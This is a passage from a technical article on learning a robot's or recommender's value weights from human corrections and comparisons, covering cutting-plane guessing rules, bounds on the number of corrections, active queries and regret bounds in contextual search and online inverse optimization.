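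The Chebyshev center, which is the center of the largest ball that fits inside the set, is the easiest of these to define and can be found with a linear program. However, it doesn't guarantee that a correction will remove any minimum fraction of the set. In a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 10, the center of the largest circle is less than half a unit from the base. If a correction's boundary runs through that center parallel to the base and the tip is kept, 91% of the triangle remains. With a height of 100, 99% remains, and the fraction approaches 100% as the triangle gets longer.

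This happens because a ball is only round in one choice of units. If the designer switches a feature from meters to centimeters, its weight changes scale, which stretches or shrinks the hypothesis set in one direction and changes where the largest ball sits within it. The center of gravity and the center of the largest inscribed ellipsoid keep their relative positions when the set is rescaled. In any triangle, both guarantee that at most 5/9 of the area remains after a correction.

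| Guess | Most that one correction can leave | How the learner finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Center of gravity | 63.2% of the set | #P-hard to compute exactly |
| Average of random points | 73.2% of the set, if off by a tenth of a standard deviation | Random walks inside the set |
| Center of largest inscribed ellipsoid | 84.4% of the ellipsoid's volume | Convex program |
| Center of enclosing ellipsoid | e^(−1/(2(d + 1))) of the ellipsoid's volume | Simple formula |
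| Analytic or volumetric center | No fixed share | Newton's method, or a related calculation |
| Center of largest inscribed ball | Almost all of the set | Linear program |

### How many corrections the pendulum should need

The simulated pendulum of Jin and colleagues illustrates these percentages. It had four weights, each between 0 and 5. With a tolerance of 0.1, learning would stop when the volume of the hypothesis set fell to 0.0016, the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2. Jin and colleagues calculated that this would take at most 55 corrections. A set of that volume can still be long in one direction.

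Their calculation assumes that each correction leaves no more than 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the set. It also gives the initial box too much volume. To keep the formula simple, it treats every weight as if it could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, which makes the starting volume 10⁴ = 10,000. The real box has a volume of 5⁴ = 625. Getting from 625 to 0.0016 means shrinking the set by a factor of 390,625, and at 75% per correction this takes

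ln(390,625) ÷ −ln(0.75) = 12.88 ÷ 0.288 = 44.8,

or 45 corrections. The same simplification raises the limit for their simulated robot arm, with five weights between 0 and 4, from 68 to 83.

The other rules give different limits for the same pendulum:

| Rule | Share left by each correction | Corrections needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosing ellipsoid | 90.5% | 145 |
| Inscribed ellipsoid, as published | 75% | 55 |
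| Inscribed ellipsoid, with the real box | 75% | 45 |
| Center of gravity, limit for any number of weights | 63.2% | 29 |
| Center of gravity, limit for four weights | 59.0% | 25 |
| Exact halving | 50% | 19 |

The enclosing ellipsoid does badly mainly because each correction removes so little of it. It also starts out larger, since the smallest ball that contains the box has almost five times the box's volume, but this accounts for only 16 of the 145 corrections.

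The difference between 45 and 29 comes from the weaker guarantee for the inscribed ellipsoid, and that guarantee is itself doubtful. If we use only the 84.4% limit on the ellipsoid's volume and the fact that the set fits inside the ellipsoid enlarged four times, we get a limit of about 100 corrections. The figures of 45 and 55 are therefore less firmly established than those for the center of gravity, though this doesn't mean that the method is likely to need 100 corrections.

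The last gap, between 29 and 19 corrections, arises because lopsided sets can keep a correction from removing a full half. Using the exact form of Grunbaum's theorem for four weights eliminates four of those ten extra corrections. The other six allow for the possibility that every correction falls at a bad angle. With the center of gravity, an ideal overseer might do better than exact halving and need fewer than 19 corrections, but could not finish in fewer than 15.

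In simulations by Jin and colleagues, the learner's weights converged on the true ones after about 20 corrections, which is close to what exact halving would predict. Their program timed each correction at random, so there was no reason for the angles to be consistently bad.

The calculation also shows that a larger initial box adds few corrections. Doubling the range of all four weights makes the starting volume 16 times larger. The limit then rises by about ten corrections if each one leaves 75% of the volume, about six with the center of gravity, and four with exact halving. This supports the advice of Jin and colleagues to make the box as large as possible while still letting the robot plan.

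## How the number of corrections grows with the number of value weights

The pendulum simulation had only four value weights. Each additional weight adds a dimension to the hypothesis set, and under some guessing rules it also lowers the share of the set that a correction is guaranteed to remove. Learning a thousand weights could take several thousand corrections or several million, depending on the rule.

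### From one cut to a total

Suppose each weight can start anywhere between −R and R, and learning stops when the hypothesis set has the volume of a cube with sides of 2ε. The volume then has to fall by a factor of (R/ε)ᵈ. If every correction leaves at most a share s of the set, the learner needs at most

K = d × log(R/ε) ÷ (−log s)

corrections. The d appears because every weight has its own range to narrow.

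Jin and colleagues use 1 − 1/d for the share, which gives

K = d × log(R/ε) ÷ (−log(1 − 1/d)).

When d is large, −ln(1 − 1/d) is close to 1/d, so K is close to d² × ln(R/ε), and doubling the number of weights roughly quadruples the number of corrections needed. For the center of gravity, Grunbaum's limit of 63.2% doesn't depend on d, so K is about 2.18 × d × ln(R/ε) and only doubles when the number of weights doubles.

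The table uses R/ε = 50, the ratio in the published pendulum calculation. The third column uses the 84.4% limit on the volume of the inscribed ellipsoid in place of the doubtful 1 − 1/d. The last column gives a lower limit, derived below.

| Weights (d) | Inscribed ellipsoid, published formula | Inscribed ellipsoid, 84.4% limit | Center of gravity | Fewest yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
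| 10 | 372 | 332 | 86 | 57 |
| 100 | 38,900 | 4,080 | 853 | 565 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 million | 47,700 | 8,529 | 5,644 |

At one correction a minute, learning a thousand weights would take about 142 hours with the center of gravity and more than seven years with the published formula.

But the published formula is only an upper bound, and the third column suggests that it is far too high for large d. The 84.4% limit is the same for any number of weights. The hypothesis set can have up to dᵈ times the ellipsoid's volume, but that factor enters the total only once. The total therefore grows in proportion to d × log(dR/ε), only slightly faster than for the center of gravity. The resulting bound is higher than the published formula with four weights but lower with ten.

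If the learner tracks only an enclosing ellipsoid, the number of corrections it needs does grow with d², where d is the number of value weights. A lucky correction can't speed up the learning, because every cut through the ellipsoid's center shrinks its volume by the same factor. A learner with many weights should therefore keep the inequalities from earlier corrections, even though this takes more computation.

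Improving accuracy takes many fewer additional corrections than adding weights does. When the learner uses the center of gravity, making ε ten times smaller adds about five corrections per weight, however accurate the learner already was.

### The one-bit limit

Could a better rule for guessing, or a better choice of questions, bring the total down much further? If the learner sets each question and hears only yes or no, it can't. After n answers there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leaves one piece of the initial set, and the pieces together cover the whole of it, so at least one piece has 1/2ⁿ of the volume or more. An overseer whose true weights lie in that piece will leave the learner with at least that much uncertainty. To guarantee the target volume, the learner therefore needs at least

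d × log₂(R/ε)

answers. The center of gravity needs at most 1.51 times as many, so no other way of asking yes-or-no questions can improve on its guarantee by more than about a third.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for the error in the weights instead of the volume. It considers d weights that add up to 1 and comparisons that can be answered with either option or a tie. One can choose on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ weightings that are all more than 2ε apart, while Q answers can form at most 3^Q different sequences. If there are fewer sequences than weightings, two weightings must produce the same sequence, and the learner's estimate will be off by more than ε for at least one of them. Q therefore has to grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε).

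These limits assume a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues also consider value models that assume only that more of each feature is never worse. In these models, the number of answers needed to find an outcome that maximizes the combined value for two people can grow exponentially with the number of features.

A learner needs fewer weights or more informative answers to get below the limit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reduces the number of weights to learn by searching only a small subspace of a neural network's parameters.

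### When the person picks the direction

A correction can carry more information than a yes-or-no answer because the person correcting the robot chooses both when to intervene and which way to push. The pendulum's plan had 31 moments at which to intervene and two directions of torque, so there were 62 possible corrections. A choice among 62 options can carry almost six bits.

In the simulation, each correction gave only one piece of information about the true weights, the sign of the torque, because the program picked the moment to correct at random. A person who steps in when the motion looks worst would also reveal something about the weights through the timing.

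A learner that only cuts away half-spaces can't use most of this information, since a cut through the center of gravity provides at most 1.44 bits. To use more, it needs a model of how people choose among the valid directions.

In the most demanding model, people always push in the direction that lowers their cost fastest. In the two-step cup example, the first plan goes out 4 cm and back 2 cm. An overseer with weights of 2 for speed and 8 for closeness would improve it fastest by pushing outward in step 1 and inward in step 2, in a ratio of 5 to 1. Only weights that add up to 10 produce this ratio, and the direction of the push rules out half of those. The learner is left with half of one diagonal of the square, whereas the ordinary cut from the same push would leave half of the square's area.

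However, the model has to be right. If the overseer pushes in a ratio of 4 to 1, the direction is less than three degrees off and still a clear improvement, but the learner keeps a different line, which doesn't contain the true weights. Jin and colleagues reject the steepest-descent assumption, which an earlier method used to learn a desired path directly.

A softer model makes some directions more likely than others without ruling any out. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) describes the same effect for comparisons. In a standard model of choice, people almost always pick the better option when it is much better, but only slightly more than half the time when the two are nearly tied. If this model is right, how often people pick an option shows how much they prefer it. Inconsistent answers can then be more informative than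 perfectly consistent ones, as long as the inconsistency follows the pattern the learner expects.

### When the machine picks the question

A learner that asks the overseer to compare two behaviors can control the boundary's angle as well as its position. Choosing questions this way is called active learning.

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a robotics method that designs pairs of motions to ask about. For each candidate pair, the learner estimates how much of the hypothesis space, by volume, each of the two answers would rule out, and it asks about the pair whose less informative answer rules out the most. Xie and colleagues class this among the methods that cut a hypothesis space, and note that it works only for weighted sums of preset features.

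In the cup example, comparing one pair of plans would remove either 75% or 25% of the square, depending on the answer, while comparing another pair would remove 64% or 36%. The rule favors the second pair because it removes at least 36%, compared with at least 25% for the first. If all weights in the square are equally likely, the second pair also removes more on average, 46% compared with 37.5%. An even split would remove 50% whatever the answer.

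Marketing researchers had reached much the same idea by 2004. In conjoint analysis, companies ask customers to choose between hypothetical products to learn how much each feature matters to them. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester designed each question from the customer's earlier answers, following two main rules. "Choice balance" means the boundary should pass through the center of the remaining set, so that each answer is about equally likely. "Symmetry" means the boundary should cut across the set's longest axis, because a cut along that axis leaves a long sliver and adds detail to what the company already knows best.

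The algorithm first finds the analytic center of the set and the longest axis of an ellipsoid around it. The two points where this axis meets the edge of the set are the weights of two imaginary customers who disagree about as much as the earlier answers allow. For each one, the algorithm designs the product that customer would like best, subject to a limit on how much a customer at the center would like it. The real customer then chooses between the two products.

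Toubia and colleagues also used larger menus, asking 354 people in a study of executive education programs to choose among four programs at a time. Each choice implies three comparisons and, if the four answers are equally likely, provides two bits, instead of the one bit from a choice between two equally likely answers. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) applies the same two rules to curved utility functions by treating the function's rise over each short interval as a weight.

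### Guarantees for chosen questions

Papers differ on how many questions these methods need in the worst case. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) constructs each pair of outcomes so that the boundary passes through the analytic center of the remaining set, and gives a total on the order of d × log(dR/ε) questions. Zilberstein and colleagues use the same center but write that it has no bound on the number of questions needed to reach a given error in the weights.

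The two statements concern different things. The classical result limits how many cuts it takes to make the set too thin to contain a ball of radius ε, but a set that thin can still be long, which leaves a large error in some combination of weights. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the method can stall without the set getting any shorter.

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, find the same gap in the marketing method. The products it designs don't always produce a cut perpendicular to the longest axis, and successive cuts can be almost parallel. Each round of their alternative finds the smallest ball that contains the set, then makes one cut through the ball's center for every free weight, with all the cuts at right angles to each other. This shrinks the ball's radius by a fixed fraction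 each round, so the set can't stay long in any direction.

The number of questions in Wei and colleagues' guarantee grows roughly as d². With ten free weights and a ratio of 50, their formula allows up to 1,100 questions before all the remaining weights are within ε of each other. A much simpler method from Ge and colleagues, which halves the range of one weight at a time, would need 90 questions to meet the same standard. Wei and colleagues' bound may be far above what their method needs in practice, and it doesn't show that controlling the length of the set has to take d² questions.

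Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare outcomes of a heart transplant system on six measures, such as years of life gained and the distance that donor hearts travel. Their algorithm asks up to 30 cutting-plane questions and then, if necessary, eliminates candidates from a long list of possible weightings until one is left. It asked 39.8 questions on average, with a range from 17 to 74. No method could guarantee the required accuracy in fewer than 12 answers, a limit found by counting how many regions of the required size fit among all the possible weightings.

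The learned weights then predicted 76% of the same people's answers to ten new comparisons, so even precise weights described their choices imperfectly. The people who gave up partway stopped after an average of 8.3 questions, which would be too few for even six weights.

### When chance picks the question

Many datasets of human preferences contain comparisons that nobody chose for their effect on the hypothesis set. With one weight, it is easy to calculate how many extra questions this requires. Six questions that each halve the interval of possible values shrink it more than fiftyfold. Questions at random points usually miss the part of the interval that is still in doubt. After n of them, the remaining interval averages about 2/n of the original length, so a fiftyfold reduction takes about 100 questions.

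Ge and colleagues prove that the gap can be unlimited. If one option in every pair is better on every feature, everyone gives the same answers whatever their weights, so the learner can't work out the weights from any number of comparisons. If the learner can choose the pairs, it needs only on the order of d × log(√d/ε) comparisons. Random pairs are enough for the easier task of predicting answers to more pairs from the same source, but the number needed grows with 1/ε instead of its logarithm.

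In simulations with six weights, Zilberstein and colleagues allowed each method up to 250 questions. The learner that asked random questions never reached the target accuracy. The learner that asked questions through the analytic center needed up to about 50, and the combined algorithm needed fewer. The learner with random questions updated its set of possible weights in the same way, so the difference came from the choice of questions.

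Simeone's master's thesis, *A Theory-Driven Approach to Large Language Models Alignment with Human Feedback*, found the same diminishing returns with a dataset of 5,240 comparisons between chatbot answers. The first few comparisons narrowed the set the most, and later ones rarely narrowed it. The thesis also derives a total number of comparisons that grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. That can't hold for large numbers of weights, because the one-bit limit grows in direct proportion to the number of weights.

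Direction-only corrections are closer to chosen questions than to random ones. The person may pick a poor angle, but the number of corrections still grows in proportion to d × log(R/ε) if each boundary passes through the center of gravity. Active questions can improve on this by cutting across the longest axis, but they limit the person to the options shown. If the learner's questions don't cover the robot's worst fault, a person who is free to correct the robot can point out that fault immediately.

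## From a small hypothesis set to fewer bad decisions

The totals above are the numbers of corrections needed to shrink the hypothesis set to a chosen volume. But the overseer cares about the learner's behavior, and even a set with a tiny volume can contain hypotheses that imply different actions.

### A small set can be a long one

With two weights and a tolerance ε of 0.1, learning stops when the area of the hypothesis set falls to 0.04, the area of a square with sides of 0.2. If the set is such a square, its center is within about 0.14 of θ*. But a strip 5 long and 0.008 wide has the same area, and its center can be 2.5 away from θ*.

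Jin and colleagues describe ε as an indicator of how close the learned weights are to the true ones. That is reasonable if the set is about equally wide in every direction, but a set with a small volume can still be wide in some directions. ε can be a less reliable indicator when there are more weights. Their pendulum simulation has four weights, and nineteen corrections that each halved the range of the same weight would reach the target volume. The learner would then know that weight to within about 0.00001 and nothing about the other three.

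The cup example can produce a strip like this. Step 2 doesn't affect how close the cup comes to the person, so a nudge during step 2 constrains only the speed weight. If the true weights are 2 for speed and 8 for closeness, and the overseer only ever corrects step 2, the learner narrows the speed weight down to 2. The closeness weight can still be anything from 0 to 10, so the learner guesses 5.

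With that guess, the arm moves the cup out 5.9 cm and back 4.2 cm, compared with the ideal 7 cm and 5 cm. Under the true weights, this plan scores 253, where lower is better, compared with 240 for the ideal plan and 348 for the learner's first plan. The closeness weight is off by 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, but the plan scores only about 5% worse than the ideal.

In other tasks the same error could do more damage. If the learner picks the worse of two behaviors, the value lost is at most the size of the difference between their features multiplied by the width of the hypothesis set in the direction of that difference. (Width is how far the set extends along a given direction.) For the strip with an area of 0.04, the loss per unit of difference is at most 0.008 when the behaviors differ only in the narrow direction, but it can be up to 5 when they differ in the long direction. The quality of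 decisions therefore depends on how wide the set is in the directions in which a task's options differ.

### Weights that no task tests

If nobody is near the arm, the closeness feature is the same for every plan. Its rate of change along any push is zero, so θ₂ drops out of the inequality, and no number of corrections will reveal it. Not knowing θ₂ does no harm until somebody sits down next to the robot.

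Amin and colleagues describe the general case, in which every available behavior scores the same on some combination of features, so the learner may never find out how much that combination matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about demonstrations by measuring how sensitive the best behavior is to each possible change in the weights. When the sensitivity to a change is zero, as it is for rewards in places the robot can't reach, demonstrations in that setting contain no information about that change.

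Earlier work found that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues have the learner try every available setting in turn. For each demonstration after that, the learner picks the setting that would reveal the most about poorly known weights. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The method can't help with weights that none of the available settings test, so some error remains in a new setting that depends on those weights, however much data the learner collects.

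A learner that can design its own tasks can do far better than one that only receives a person's corrections to one robot in one room. Amin and colleagues consider a reward with a separate weight for every state of the world, each between −1 and 1. In their construction, the person can stay in any state or leave it for a reference state, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. One demonstration shows whether the person would stay in or leave each state, so the learner can halve the range of possible values for every weight at once. After four demonstrations, the learner knows every weight to within 0.1, whether there are ten weights or ten thousand.

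Corrections can also end early. In the method of Xie and colleagues, the overseer can declare the robot satisfactory at any point, and the learner then keeps its current guess. If that had happened after the two corrections in the worked cup example, a third of the original square would have remained. No further cuts arrive after that point, so the target volume is irrelevant. The overseer may be silent because the behavior is good, or because they have stopped watching or haven't noticed a fault. The half-space method doesn't use the silence as evidence for any of these.

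### Requiring only an acceptable guess

Xie and colleagues avoid the problem of shape by changing the goal. Their learner only needs a guess in the acceptable set, which contains the weights whose behavior the overseer would leave uncorrected, rather than θ* itself. They assume that this set contains a ball of radius ρ and that no correction rules out any part of that ball.

The argument is short. As long as the learner's guess is unacceptable, the overseer corrects it, and the correction removes part of the hypothesis set. The ball stays inside the set throughout, so the set's volume can never fall below the ball's. But each correction shrinks the volume by at least a fixed percentage, so only a limited number of corrections can occur before one of the guesses is acceptable. With their percentage, the limit is

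K = ln(volume of ball ÷ volume of initial box) ÷ ln(1 − 1/d),

rounded up.

A ball with a radius of 0.02 doesn't fit inside a strip 0.008 wide, so the learner must have made an acceptable guess before the set became that thin. In the cup example, the overseer couldn't have kept correcting only step 2, because once the guessed speed weight was within ρ of its true value, a vertical boundary through the guess could have cut into the ball. The overseer would then have had to correct step 1.

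Xie and colleagues apply the formula to their simulated pendulum, which has two unknown weights, each between −6 and 2. The box has an area of 64, and the ball is a disc with a radius of 0.02. They report a limit of 17.28 corrections. However, the disc's area is π × 0.02², or about 0.00126, and the formula then gives

ln(0.00126 ÷ 64) ÷ ln(0.5) = 15.6.

Leaving out π gives 17.29, which suggests that they omitted it. The corrected limit is 16 corrections.

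The limit also relies on the doubtful figure of 1 − 1/d. The safer figure is the 84.4% limit on the volume of the largest inscribed ellipsoid, which is never smaller than the ball. With that figure, the limit is about 63 corrections, but the simulated pendulum needed only about 12. A simulated robot arm with five weights and a ball of radius 0.2 needed 25 to 30 corrections, and the published formula gives a limit of 69.

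The assumption about the ball requires more of the overseer than it may seem. A correction keeps the whole ball only if it is an improvement under every set of weights in the ball, not just under θ*, so fewer than half of all directions qualify. With two weights and a guess two radii from the ball's center, half of all possible cuts through the guess keep the center, but only a third keep the entire ball. If the guess is at the edge of the ball, only one direction works. The overseer therefore still needs some of the precision near the goal that direction-only corrections were supposed to make unnecessary.

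The problem is mild if the acceptable set is much larger than the ball inside it, because the overseer then corrects only guesses that are some distance from the ball. A designer can also assume a smaller ball. With two weights, halving the radius adds two corrections to the published limit. But nobody knows the size of the acceptable set in advance, and Xie and colleagues treat ρ as a deliberate underestimate.

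### Counting the overseer's surprises

Amin and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee without assuming a ball. They bound the total number of surprises, which are tasks where the learner's behavior falls short of the best possible by more than ε and the person demonstrates the best behavior. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

Amin and colleagues' proof uses the size of the mistake. The demonstrated behavior beats the learner's choice by more than ε under θ*, but not at all under the learner's guess, so θ* can't lie just inside the boundary that runs through the guess. They scale the features so that, for any one behavior, their absolute values add up to at most 1. A cut can then eliminate only weights that differ from θ* by more than ε/2 on at least one feature, so a small cube around θ* survives every cut. The cube serves the same purpose as the ball of Xie and colleagues,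 but it follows from the definition of a surprise.

With weights between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

which grows in proportion to d² log(d/ε). For four weights and an ε of 0.1, this is about 175. The d² comes from the enclosing ellipsoid, which shrinks slowly. If the learner guessed the center of gravity of the hypothesis set instead, the same cube and Grunbaum's theorem would limit the number of surprises to about 2.18 × d × ln(4/ε), or 32 in this case. No method can do much better in the worst case. Amin and colleagues construct tasks that each test one weight, with the threshold in the middle of the range that is still possible. Any learner gets about half of these wrong, so the number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε).

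Under this guarantee, the hypothesis set can end up with any shape. If it is a long strip, either no task ever depends on the long direction, or one does and the surprise shortens the strip. But the guarantee doesn't limit how late the surprises come or how bad each one is. A learner could behave well for years and then make a serious mistake in the first task that depends on a neglected weight.

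The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to direction-only corrections, because it relies on the person revealing the best behavior. The difference between that behavior and the learner's choice accounts for all of the loss, which keeps the boundary away from θ*. A direction-only correction needs to be only a slight improvement. If the overseer pushes at almost 90 degrees to the ideal direction, the boundary can pass extremely close to θ*, however bad the robot's plan was.

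An extra condition on the pushes would restore the margin. Suppose the true cost is a convex function of the robot's commands, and every push is within some fixed angle, such as 60 degrees, of the direction that lowers the cost fastest. A plan that is much worse than the best one then has a steep gradient, so the push lowers the cost at a substantial rate, and the boundary has to stay some distance from θ*. The overseer still wouldn't have to judge how far to push, but a push anywhere within 90 degrees of the best direction would no longer be good enough.

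### Width and contextual search

A related line of work started with pricing. A seller offers a series of different products to buyers who all value features in the same way. For each product, the seller sees the features, sets a price and learns only whether the price was too high. In the general problem, called contextual search, the learner sees a direction, guesses the value of θ* along it, and learns whether the true value is higher or lower.

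The answer is as simple as a direction-only correction, and long, thin hypothesis sets are a problem here too. If the learner chooses each guess to halve the set's volume, and many of the directions are ones in which the set is already narrow, the halvings will only refine details. The set will still be wide when an unfamiliar direction comes up.

Ilan Lobel, Renato Paes Leme and Adrian Vladu (2018), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, solved this by measuring a different volume. Once the set becomes narrower than a threshold in some direction, their learner flattens the set along that direction and measures its volume in the remaining dimensions. The strip with an area of 0.04 becomes a line segment with a length of 5, and later cuts have to shorten the segment to count as progress. Since the learner can drop each of the d directions only once, the number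 of guesses that are off by more than ε is at most on the order of d × log(d/ε).

Later methods instead pad the set with a margin of width r on all sides and measure the padded volume. A margin of 0.1 increases the area of the square with sides of 0.2 from 0.04 to 0.15, but it increases the area of the 5 by 0.008 strip from 0.04 to 1.07. The padded area is large whenever the set is long, so a method that steadily reduces the padded area can't leave a long, thin strip behind. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021), Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues describe an algorithm that sets the margin in proportion to the set's width in the current direction and chooses each guess so that the boundary halves the padded volume. Its total error is on the order of d × log d, however many rounds there are.

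*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) lowers the limit on total error to the order of √d when weights and directions have a length of at most 1. The method tolerates some wrong answers, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The best earlier limit that allowed for wrong answers grew as the 25th power of d.

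In contextual search, the learner knows the direction before it guesses, so it knows the boundary's angle and can choose where to put the boundary. With direction-only corrections, the learner has to commit to a plan before the overseer chooses the direction.

### Low regret when the person picks the cut

Gollapudi and colleagues study the case where the direction comes after the guess. Their example is a map service that recommends a route and then records which route the driver takes. They assume that the driver always takes the best route, so whenever the driver ignores the recommendation, the service learns that the chosen route is better. This gives a half-space, as a comparison does. The regret is the total value that drivers would lose if they always followed the recommendations.

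They reduce this to a question about cutting planes. The regret of a cutting-plane method is the sum, over all cuts, of the distance between θ* and the cut's boundary. If that sum is small, so is the total value lost on recommendations, because the loss in each round is at most twice that round's distance. Standard cutting-plane theory doesn't limit this sum. It shows that the learner will soon receive a cut that passes close to θ*, but the next cut may be far from θ* again.

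The solution is to pad the hypothesis set by a margin of 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds, and guess the center of gravity of the padded set. Whenever the hypothesis set is at least 50d/T wide in the direction of the cut, the cut reduces the padded volume by at least 10%. The padded volume can't fall below that of a ball with radius 1/T, so there are at most on the order of d × log T such rounds. In all other rounds, the set is narrower than 50d/T in that direction, so the losses add up to at most 50d. The total regret is therefore on the order of d × log T.

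The constants are large. With four weights and 1,000 rounds, the steps of the proof limit the loss to about 780, compared with a maximum possible loss of 2,000.

Gollapudi and colleagues also analyze the center of the largest inscribed ellipsoid, which Jin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use as their guess. The upper limit on its regret doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but it grows on the order of d^(2(d + 1)). With four weights, this is already about a million, before multiplying by a constant. The ordinary center of gravity, without padding, has the same kind of limit. They could not prove that either rule actually performs this badly, and leave the question open. Still, the correction methods' guessing rule has a weak guarantee when we measure total error instead of volume.

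The results about cuts, unlike those about routes, apply to direction-only corrections, because they allow any valid half-space whose boundary passes through the guess. The distance from θ* to that boundary is proportional to the rate at which the overseer's push would have lowered the true cost. With the padded center of gravity, the total of these distances grows only with log T, so eventually most pushes would lower the true cost only very slowly. This means the robot's plans are close to the best if the overseer always pushes in a good direction, but they may still be poor if the overseer picks directions that barely lower the true cost.

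### Feedback that improves without being the best

Corrections usually show a better option, not the best one. Gollapudi and colleagues consider a version of their problem with this weaker feedback, in which the service offers a short list and the user picks something at least as good as everything on it. If the list has only one item, the user can accept it, and the service learns nothing. With two items, the service can learn by pairing its recommendation with a random option, but its regret is then proportional to the total number of options. With lists of two and a very large number of options, any method's regret can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

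Coactive learning, which Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2012, avoids this by assuming that improvements are reasonably large. The learner presents an option, such as a ranking of search results, and the user returns a better one. The user's option must close at least a fraction α of the gap between the learner's option and the best one available. The learner then subtracts the features of its own option from those of the user's and adds the difference to its weights.

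The total value lost over T rounds is at most

2R‖θ*‖√T ÷ α,

where R is the greatest length of any option's feature vector. The proof compares two quantities. The learner presented the option that scored highest under its current weights, so the difference it adds never points in the same direction as those weights. For this reason, the length of the weight vector grows slowly, to at most 2R√T. Meanwhile, each update increases the inner product of the learner's weights with θ* by exactly the value that the user's option gained. That inner product can't exceed 2R√T × ‖θ*‖, so the gains can't add up to more than this. Since each gain is at least a fraction α of the loss, dividing by α gives the limit.

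This limit doesn't depend on the number of weights, and the learner doesn't need to compute a center. But the limit grows with √T, so the losses may continue forever, although they become rarer or smaller. With ten weights (d = 10), and ignoring constants, √T is smaller than d × ln T until about 10,000 rounds. The simple method may therefore have the better guarantee for a system with many weights and a limited number of corrections.

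The fraction α makes the magnitude of a correction matter again. An infinitesimal push closes almost none of the gap, so α is close to zero and the limit becomes useless. To use this method, the robot would have to turn each push into a step of definite size, which could overshoot near the goal.

### From d ln T to √d

Economists and operations researchers study the map-service problem under the name online inverse linear optimization. In each round, the learner recommends one of the available actions and then sees the action that is best under θ*. Before Gollapudi and colleagues, one group had limited the regret to the order of √T and another to the order of d⁴ × ln T.

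Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, matched the d × ln T bound of Gollapudi and colleagues with much less computation. A method that stores every past inequality slows down as rounds accumulate, and they estimate that the earlier method's work per round grows at least with the cube of T. Their own learner uses the online Newton step, a standard optimization method. It stores only its current guess and a matrix recording the directions that past feedback has covered, so its work per round stays constant. It changes the guess less in directions already covered.

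They also proved that no method can have regret below the order of d. In 2026, two groups reached that order with no dependence on T. But in September, Sakaue's *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) proved an upper limit on the order of √d and a matching lower limit.

The results are consistent because they use different scales. Both lower bounds come from the same construction, in which each of the d true weights is randomly set to 1/√d or −1/√d. In each of the first d rounds, the learner chooses a number between −c and c. The best choice is either c or −c, depending on the sign of one weight that no earlier round has tested. The learner has no information about that sign, so it gains nothing on average, while the best action gains c/√d.

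With d = 100 weights, 1/√d is 0.1. If actions range from −1 to 1, the learner loses 0.1 per round on average, or 10 (√d) over the first 100 rounds. The 2025 lower limit allows the range of actions to grow with √d. If actions range from −10 to 10, the learner loses 1 per round on average, or 100 (d) in total. The later paper rules out this wider range by requiring every action to have a length of at most 1.

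The first method to reach √d compares the available actions in pairs, at several levels of accuracy, instead of cutting a hypothesis set. It then chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities set so that no single action beats the mixture in these comparisons. It doesn't have to settle on one guess for the weights. The proof gives a limit of 2²¹ × √d. With four weights, this improves on the obvious maximum only after about two million rounds, although Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant. Nobody has shown that this method can run in a reasonable time with many weights. A separate method by Gupta and colleagues (2026) also reaches √d. It builds on updates like the online Newton step, but discards old information about a direction once the guess has moved far enough along it. Sakaue used this idea for the result on contextual search.

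Even with a limit on regret, the learner may keep making suboptimal recommendations forever, as long as their losses become small enough for the total to stay finite. The limit also doesn't mean that √d corrections are enough to learn d weights.

Most of these results assume that the person reveals the best available action, which is much more than a direction:

| Work | What the person reveals | What the guarantee limits | How it grows |
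|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A direction that is valid for every point in a ball | Corrections before an acceptable guess | About d² × log(1/ρ) |
| Amin and colleagues | The best behavior, after a bad choice | Surprises | d² × log(d/ε) |
| Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu | "Higher" or "lower" along a known direction | Guesses off by more than ε | d × log(d/ε) |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | The best action | Total value lost | d × log T |
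| Shivaswamy and Joachims | An action that closes a fraction α of the gap | Total value lost | √T/α |
| Sakaue | The best action | Total value lost | √d |

One of the 2026 methods with a limit on the order of d comes closer to ordinary corrections. According to Sakaue's review, Cai and colleagues let the person return any action at least as good as the recommendation, but they measure the loss against the returned actions instead of the best ones. If the person only suggests small improvements, the learner soon does about as well as those suggestions, which may be far from what the person would ideally want.

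### When the better guarantee lost

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) compared a cutting-plane method with simpler ones in a driving simulation. The learner controlled a car on a three-lane highway, with a slower car in its way. The features were the car's speed, whether it stayed on the road and whether it had collided. The learner had to work out how the weight of each feature depended on a context that changed between rounds. For example, an ambulance would drive fast and might leave the road, while a bus would put safety first.

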